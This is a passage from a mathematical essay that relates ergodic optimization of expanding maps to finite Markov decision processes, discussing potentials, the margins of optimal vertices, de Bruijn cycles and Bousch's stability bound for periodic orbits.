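Getting from zero entropy to a periodic optimum takes two more steps, which Jenkinson sketches. Contreras showed that if the optimum has zero entropy, its orbits contain stretches that nearly close up, with a gap between the two ends as small as we like compared with the distances between the other points. Yuan and Hunt had already shown how to use such stretches. Closing the gap gives a periodic orbit whose total loss per round is at most a constant times the gap. We then subtract ε times the distance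 to this orbit from the reward. Any other orbit must at some point move away from the periodic orbit by a distance comparable to the spacing of its points. If that spacing is large enough compared with the gap, the resulting penalty is greater than the periodic orbit's loss.

This method fails if the rewards must also be close in their second derivatives. A twice differentiable, nonnegative penalty that vanishes on the orbit has zero slope there. If its second derivative is at most ε, the penalty at distance d is at most εd²/2 instead of εd. When the spacing is very small, this bound can be much less than the gap, and the penalty then no longer offsets the loss.

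Gao, Shen and Zhang (2025), in *Typicality of periodic optimization over an expanding circle map*, avoid this problem by working with real-analytic functions, whose maximizing measures are already known to have zero entropy. They show that when such a function has no periodic maximizing measure, its maximizing measures usually resemble Sturmian ones. Any such function with a unique maximizing measure must satisfy an identity that a suitable small change to the function breaks.

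They conclude that, for any real-analytic expanding circle map and every r from 1 to infinity, an open dense set of r times continuously differentiable rewards have a unique and periodic optimum. They also prove a probabilistic version for real-analytic rewards, using a fixed sequence of functions φ₁, φ₂, .... If the coefficients t₁, t₂, ... are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, then for any real-analytic f in a suitable space, f + t₁φ₁ + t₂φ₂ + ... has a unique and periodic optimum with probability 1.

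The open dense result also holds for many expanding circle maps that are not analytic. Yuan and Hunt conjectured that it holds for all such maps that are r times continuously differentiable. Earlier work proved this for r = 1, but Gao and colleagues describe the r ≥ 2 case as still open.

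## What takes the place of smoothness when there are finitely many states?

Every function on a finite set is Lipschitz. If any two distinct points are at least δ apart and the function's values span a range R, its Lipschitz constant is at most R/δ. Requiring a smooth reward therefore does not rule out any vertex of the occupancy polytope X, whatever distance we choose between states.

Rewards on finitely many states behave like Lipschitz rewards for an expanding map, rather than like arbitrary continuous rewards, some of which single out fair coin flips. The revelation theorem gives every such Lipschitz reward a potential correction, and every reward on finitely many states has one too.

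### A potential for every finite reward

Kallenberg pairs the linear programme over X with a second one, which confirmed the maximum in the example with three states in a row. With h(s) written for the numbers u(s), it looks for the smallest v that allows

r(s,a) + Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) h(s') − h(s) ≤ v for every s and a.

X is non-empty and bounded, so linear-programming duality guarantees a solution in which v equals the best average reward over X. For comparison, *Ergodic optimization of Birkhoff averages and Lyapunov exponents* (2017) states the conclusion of the revelation theorem as

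f(x) + h(T(x)) − h(x) ≤ β(f),

which is the earlier inequality with the sign of h reversed. The two bounds differ only in that the agent's next state may be random, so the finite version uses the expected value of h there.

By the same averaging argument as for Lipschitz rewards, every state-action pair that an optimal x uses must reach v exactly. If x is the only optimum, we can also choose h so that every unused pair falls short of v. To see this, let m be the margin, the difference in average reward between x and the second-best vertex, and raise the reward of every unused pair by m. Since x gains nothing and no other vertex gains more than m, x is still optimal and the best average is still v. By duality, the raised reward has a potential h. With the same h, the original reward satisfies

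r(s,a) + Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) h(s') − h(s) ≤ v − m for every unused pair.

Linear programmers call this strict complementarity. Conversely, suppose some h gives equality on the pairs a vertex uses and strict inequality on all others. Then any distribution with average v uses only the vertex's pairs, so by the support test it must be that vertex. The vertex is therefore the unique optimum.

Not every optimal choice of h has this property. In Kallenberg's three-state example, where remaining in state 3 earns 4 per step, we might set h(s) to the total reward the agent collects on its way to state 3, minus 4 for each step. Then h(3) = 0, h(2) = 1 − 4 = −3 and h(1) = −3 + 0 − 4 = −7. All the inequalities hold, but the moves from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, which the optimal distribution never uses, reach 4 exactly. Kallenberg's own solution, with values 0, 3 and 5, leaves every unused pair short of 4 by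 at least 1, which is also the size of the margin.

If the best average depends on the starting state, a single number v gives a tight bound only for the most favourable starts. The programme paired with the larger one therefore has a value v(s) for each state, and requires v(s) to be at least the expected value of v at the next state under every action. For example, the fork leads to room A with probability 0.6 and to room B with probability 0.4. If working earns 3 in A and 1 in B, and resting earns nothing, the values are 3 in A, 1 in B and 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 at the fork.

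### Matching the two settings

For Lipschitz rewards, the locking property is similar to a positive margin. *Ergodic optimization of Birkhoff averages and Lyapunov exponents* says that a measure has this property if it is the unique maximizing measure of some function and of all sufficiently close functions. Yuan and Hunt showed that, among Lipschitz functions, only measures on periodic orbits can have it. In a finite MDP, every vertex has the property, because the rewards that single out a vertex form an open cone.

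The argument for strict complementarity also works for a locked periodic orbit O. Adding a small multiple η of the distance to O raises the reward everywhere off the orbit but leaves O optimal. If we adjust the original reward by the potential for the raised reward, the result is at most β(f) minus η times the distance to O.

| | Finite MDP | Expanding map with a Lipschitz reward |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | r(s,a) + Σₛ' P(s'\|s,a) h(s') − h(s) ≤ v | f(x) + h(T(x)) − h(x) ≤ β(f) |
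| Potential h | A list of numbers, from duality | A Lipschitz function, from the revelation theorem |
| An optimum | Uses only pairs where equality holds | Has its support where equality holds |
| Some reward singles it out | If no other member of X has its support inside the same set of pairs | If its support carries no other invariant measure |
| Shortfall elsewhere | At least the margin, for a suitable h | At least η times the distance to the orbit, if the orbit is locked |

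The potential also limits how far ahead of the long-run average the agent can get. Summing the upper bound over n steps cancels all the potentials except the first and the last, so the expected total reward is at most

nv + max h − min h.

The surplus is therefore bounded for every finite reward, unlike that of a continuous reward that singles out fair coin flips.

The support test compares a distribution only with others that the transition probabilities allow. Suppose each of two states has a single action, which leads to either state with probability 1/2. The agent's path is then a sequence of fair coin flips, and every reward singles out its long-run distribution because no other is achievable. In the stay-or-switch process, the agent has to produce the coin flips itself, so the test compares the resulting distribution with those from every other way of choosing actions.

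### Rewards that depend on two symbols

Sequences of 0s and 1s connect the two settings. The shift map deletes the first symbol of a sequence, just as the doubling map deletes the first binary digit. A reward that depends only on the first two symbols is a reward r(s,a) for the stay-or-switch process with states 0 and 1, where 00 and 11 mean staying and 01 and 10 mean switching. X is again a triangle, and its vertices correspond to the sequences that repeat 0, repeat 1 and alternate between them.

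Jenkinson works out the family

f(x) = θx₁ + x₂ − (θ + 2)x₁x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the first two symbols and θ is any real number. The four words have rewards 0 for 00, 1 for 01, θ for 10 and −1 for 11. Repeating 0 therefore averages 0, repeating 1 averages −1, and alternating averages (1 + θ)/2. Alternating is the unique optimum if θ > −1, and repeating 0 is the unique optimum if θ < −1. Repeating 1 is never optimal.

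Every potential for this process has the form h(0) = 0, h(1) = −c, apart from an added constant. The corrected rewards are

| Word | Corrected reward |
|---|---|
| 00 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 − c |
| 10 | θ + c |
| 11 | −1 |

For θ > −1, both switching words must have corrected reward (1 + θ)/2, so c must be (1 − θ)/2. For θ < −1, the best average is 0, and any c from 1 to −θ keeps all four corrected rewards at or below 0. Jenkinson uses c = 1, which is enough to identify the optimum but gives 01 a corrected reward of 0, even though 01 never occurs in the optimum. Any c strictly between 1 and −θ avoids this. For example, with θ = −3 and c = 2, the three unused words each have corrected reward −1.

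At θ = −1, repeating 0 and alternating between 0 and 1 tie for the highest average reward. With c = 1, the corrected reward is 0 for every word except 11, so the maximizing measures are the invariant measures on sequences with no two 1s in a row. There are many, including random ones such as the process that flips a coin to choose the next symbol after each 0 and always writes 0 after a 1. They fill only an edge of the triangle, because most of them have the same frequencies of the four two-symbol words as other maximizing measures.

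The margin is |θ + 1|/2 for θ ≥ −3, so it shrinks to zero as θ approaches −1. The optimal behaviour stays the same up to θ = −1 and then jumps to the other vertex.

### Longer blocks

If the reward depends on k symbols, we can use the last k − 1 symbols as the state and let the agent's action be to append a 0 or a 1. This gives 2^(k−1) states and 2^k state-action pairs, one for each word of length k. These moves form a de Bruijn graph. Since every transition is deterministic, the vertices of X correspond to the graph's simple cycles, and X has dimension 2^(k−1).

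With three symbols there are four states and six simple cycles, which repeat 0, 1, 01, 001, 011 and 0011. X has dimension 4, and a simplex of that dimension has only five vertices, so X is not a simplex. The following two mixtures have the same word frequencies:

- one half repeating 001 and one half repeating 011;
- one third repeating 01 and two thirds repeating 0011.

Mixing the repetitions of 001 and 011 equally gives the same three-symbol word frequencies as mixing the repetitions of 01 and 0011 with weights 1/3 and 2/3. In both mixtures, every three-symbol word has frequency 1/6 except 000 and 111, which never occur. So if a reward that depends on three consecutive symbols makes the repetitions of 001 and 011 both optimal, it also makes those of 01 and 0011 optimal. A reward that depends on four consecutive symbols can separate the mixtures, because the word 0011 has frequency 1/6 in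 the second and never occurs in the first. With four symbols, X has dimension 8 and 19 vertices, whereas a simplex of that dimension has nine.

Chazottes, Gambaudo and colleagues (2010) prove in *On the finite-dimensional marginals of shift-invariant measures* that the vertices are periodic orbits for any finite alphabet. They take word frequencies that satisfy flow balance and build a Markov chain with those frequencies. If the chain's graph is more than a single cycle, it contains a smaller cycle whose frequencies have smaller support, so by the support test the original frequencies are not a vertex.

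They also give an example with four letters in which all three-letter words without repeated letters are equally frequent. Mixing cycles of three different letters produces these frequencies, and so does mixing cycles of all four. They conclude that vertices are not a perfect finite analogue of ergodic measures, since an invariant measure can be written as a mixture of ergodic ones in only one way.

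The uniqueness appears only in the limit as k grows. The frequencies of words of every length completely determine an invariant measure, so these polytopes together determine the set of invariant measures. Two different mixtures of ergodic measures may agree on all words up to some length, but they differ on some longer word.

Fair coin flips become an extreme point only in this limit. For every k, they give all words of length k the same frequency, which puts them in the interior of the polytope. Some periodic orbit of period 2^k has the same frequencies, so no reward on k symbols can distinguish it from coin flips. For example, repeating 0011 gives each two-symbol word frequency 1/4, and repeating 00010111 gives each three-symbol word frequency 1/8. Every periodic orbit becomes a vertex at some word length, which is three for the orbit of 0011.

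These results depend on time being one-dimensional. Chazottes and colleagues also consider infinite grids of symbols in two or more dimensions, where the counterpart of a reward on k symbols is a reward on small patterns. Some finite lists of forbidden patterns allow only one invariant measure, under which the ratio of two pattern frequencies can be irrational. A reward of −1 for every forbidden pattern singles out this measure, although it isn't periodic. For large enough patterns, no algorithm can compute the set of achievable frequencies to arbitrary accuracy.

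### What smoothness controls as blocks lengthen

Any continuous reward f on sequences is a limit of rewards fₖ that depend on only k symbols. For instance, we can define fₖ by keeping the first k symbols of a sequence, replacing the rest with zeros, and applying f. Each fₖ is a finite reward, so it has a potential hₖ and a periodic optimum. The smoothness of f affects whether the potentials hₖ stay bounded as k grows.

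Let two sequences that first differ at the kth symbol be a distance 2^−k apart. If f has Lipschitz constant L, so does every fₖ, and we can choose each hₖ with Lipschitz constant at most L by the estimate in the revelation theorem. No two sequences are more than 1/2 apart, so each hₖ varies by at most L/2.

If f singles out fair coin flips, the range of hₖ must tend to infinity. Otherwise the range would be at most some B for infinitely many k, and for those k no orbit could collect more than nβ(fₖ) + B in n steps. In the limit, the surplus of f would also be at most B, which is impossible. The lengths of the optimal cycles of fₖ must also tend to infinity, because the measures on these cycles converge to fair coin flips.

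Bochi and Zhang (2015), in *Ergodic optimization of prevalent super-continuous functions*, study typical rewards on sequences by approximating them with Haar wavelets, which are simple step functions. This reduces the approximate problem to finding a cycle with the highest mean reward in a finite de Bruijn graph. If a reward f has Lipschitz constant L, its approximation fₖ differs from it by at most L/2^(k+1). If the best cycle's mean reward under fₖ exceeds that of every other simple cycle in the graph by more than twice this error, none of those other cycles can be optimal for f. A longer orbit that mostly follows the best cycle but occasionally leaves it may still do better, so f needs some regularity to rule that out.

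The approximation is also difficult because there are so many cycles. For k = 7, 2²⁶ cycles (about 67 million) visit all 64 states. Bochi and Zhang assume that the reward depends extremely weakly on distant symbols. Let Aₙ bound, up to a constant factor, the difference in reward between sequences that first differ at the nth symbol. As Jenkinson reports, their condition is that Aₙ₊₁/Aₙ is at most a constant times 2^(−2^(n+2)), and this power of 2 is 2⁻¹²⁸ for n = 5. They prove that, under this condition, each reward in a prevalent set has a unique optimum that is periodic and locked.

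*Ergodic Optimization of Super-continuous Functions in the Shift* (2011) assumes only that Aₙ₊₁/Aₙ tends to zero, but it proves a topological result, that every reward in an open dense set has a periodic optimum.

Bochi and Zhang asked whether their prevalence result extends to Lipschitz rewards. *On the prevalence of the periodicity of maximizing measures* (2023) extends it to larger spaces of Hölder functions, and *Prevalence of the periodicity of maximizing measures* (2026) proves it for Lipschitz rewards on subshifts of finite type, the systems of sequences that avoid a finite list of words. The analogue in a finite MDP is that a randomly drawn reward has a positive margin with probability 1.

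### How large a margin can be

A single finite MDP involves no limit, but the size of the reward still matters. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 multiplies its margin by 1,000 without changing the optimum, so margins are comparable only between rewards of the same size. We therefore assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Under deterministic transitions, the reward that gives 1 to the state-action pairs a vertex uses and 0 to the rest has a margin of at least 1/|S|, because any other vertex is a cycle of at most |S| moves, at least one of which has reward 0. In some MDPs, no reward gives a larger margin. For example, suppose the states form a ring and only one state has a choice, between two actions that both lead to the next state. The two vertices differ only in that action, which is taken 1/|S| of the time, so their average rewards differ by at most 1/|S|.

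With random transitions the margin can be much smaller. Suppose an agent climbs a ladder of n states. At each state below the top, it moves up with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the bottom. At the top it chooses between two actions that both lead to the bottom. The agent spends 1/(2ⁿ − 1) of its time at the top, so no reward can give either choice a margin larger than this. For 20 states, the limit is about one in a million. In general, if two vertices come from policies that differ only in the action taken in a state with frequency ε, neither vertex can have a margin larger than ε.

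A margin of m protects the optimum against errors of less than m/2 in each reward. Such errors change the average reward under every distribution by less than m/2, so they can't close a gap of m. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* uses a "robustness margin" for a similar purpose with discounted rewards. It points out that the agent's response doesn't vary continuously with its reward, so a small error in the designer's model can cause a large loss.

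The optimum can sometimes withstand reward errors much larger than the guaranteed m/2. On the ladder, if the intended action at the top has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, any error below 1/2 leaves the optimum unchanged, even though the margin is only one in a million. The margin is small because the agent rarely makes that choice, and errors in the rewards for it have little effect on the average for the same reason.

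A small margin is a real weakness when the competing vertices are far apart. Consider a slow version of the stay-or-switch process:

- States A and B each have one action. At every step the agent leaves with probability p, and otherwise stays.
- On leaving A it reaches a gate where it can go back to A or across to B. On leaving B it reaches another gate, with the same choice.

The vertices are the visitation distributions of three policies, which always go back to A, always go back to B, or always cross. The crossing distribution is the equal mixture of the other two, with the weight on going back moved to crossing. An agent spends only p/(1+p) of its time at the gates, so no reward with values between 0 and 1 can give crossing a margin above p/(1+p). A reward of 1 for each crossing and 0 for everything else achieves this margin.

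For p = 0.001, the margin is again about 0.001, but now an error of that size in each reward can change the optimum. If the agent receives 0.001 too much in A and 0.001 too little in B, and the errors at the gates also favour going back to A, it will settle around A instead of crossing. A designer who wants the agent to divide its time between A and B has to specify the rewards to that accuracy.

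### Long cycles

When the agent has many shortcuts, a long cycle can have only a slightly higher average reward than the best shorter cycle. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other or stay put, and let v be the average reward on a cycle of N states, where N is even. Cutting the cycle into two equal halves and sending the last state of each half back to its first replaces two of the N moves, so the total reward falls by at most 2. At least one half therefore has an average reward of at least v − 2/N.

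Suppose we add 2/N to every reward on that half and subtract 2/N from all the others. The half's average reward rises by 2/N. The long cycle shares all but one of the half's moves, but slightly more than half of its own moves lose reward, so its average falls a little. The long cycle is then no longer optimal. But on the ring with a single choice, an optimum can stay optimal under reward errors just below 1/2, however many states there are, because the agent can't take a shortcut.

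*Nouvelle preuve d'un théorème de Yuan et Hunt* (Bousch, 2008) proves a bound of the same order for Lipschitz rewards. Its framework covers deterministic MDPs as well as dynamical systems, and consists of a space of states and a space of moves, where each move has a starting state and an end state. The measures to compare are the distributions over moves that satisfy flow balance, meaning that the starting state and the end state have the same distribution.

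For an expanding map, suppose that f has Lipschitz constant at most 1 and that an orbit of N ≥ 2 points remains optimal after every change to f with Lipschitz constant at most η. Then

N < 6C(1 + 1/η),

where C limits how much steeper the potential can be than the reward. Bousch minimises averages rather than maximising them, but reversing the sign of f converts one problem into the other. For the doubling map C = 1, so if N > 6, a change with Lipschitz constant 6/(N − 6) is always enough to make some other measure better.

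The proof compares f + g with f − g, where g is a small function that averages zero over the orbit. The orbit is optimal for both, so each has a potential with Lipschitz constant at most C(1 + η), and both upper bounds are equalities on the orbit. Subtracting one equality from the other and halving shows that, on the orbit, g equals the correction given by a potential whose Lipschitz constant is also at most C(1 + η).

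On a long orbit, however, a g with a small Lipschitz constant may require a potential with a large one. For example, if g is 1 on the first half of the orbit and −1 on the second, its running total climbs to N/2 before returning to zero. For any orbit, Bousch constructs a g with Lipschitz constant at most η whose potential has a Lipschitz constant greater than ηN/6. This gives the bound ηN/6 < C(1 + η).

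Jenkinson's survey restates the result without requiring f to have Lipschitz constant at most 1, but the result is false without that requirement. Bousch proves that if the reward is minus the distance to a periodic orbit, that orbit stays optimal after any sufficiently small Lipschitz change. If we multiply this reward by a large enough number, the orbit stays optimal after changes up to any size we choose. To extend the result to a general f, we have to multiply the size of the change by the Lipschitz constant of f.

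The survey's constant is also larger than necessary. The survey uses the Lipschitz constant of the doubling map, which is 2, while Bousch uses the smaller of that constant and 1. For an orbit of period 100 and a reward with Lipschitz constant 1, the survey gives a disruptive change of size 12/88 (about 0.136), while Bousch's original gives 6/94 (about 0.064).

Short orbits can be much more stable. Bousch's argument gives an explicit guarantee for the orbit of 1/3 and 2/3 under the doubling map. Let g take the values t and −t at these two points. Since the points are 1/3 apart, g has Lipschitz constant 6t. Its potential needs to differ by only t between them, so the potential's constant is 3t, half as large. Bousch's formula then gives η = 1/(1 + 3 × 1/2) = 0.4. This means that the orbit stays optimal for the reward "minus the distance to the orbit" after any change with Lipschitz constant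 up to 0.4.

Proofs that periodic optima are typical have to find periodic orbits that a small change to the reward can make optimal. Contreras's proof first shows that typical optima have zero entropy. *Ergodic optimization theory for a class of typical maps* (2019) instead looks directly for periodic orbits that stay close to a given invariant set, with periods that aren't too large and points that aren't too close together. Hunt and Ott had conjectured that, in typical families of rewards with finitely many parameters, the volume of parameters for which the best orbit has period p or more shrinks exponentially with p.
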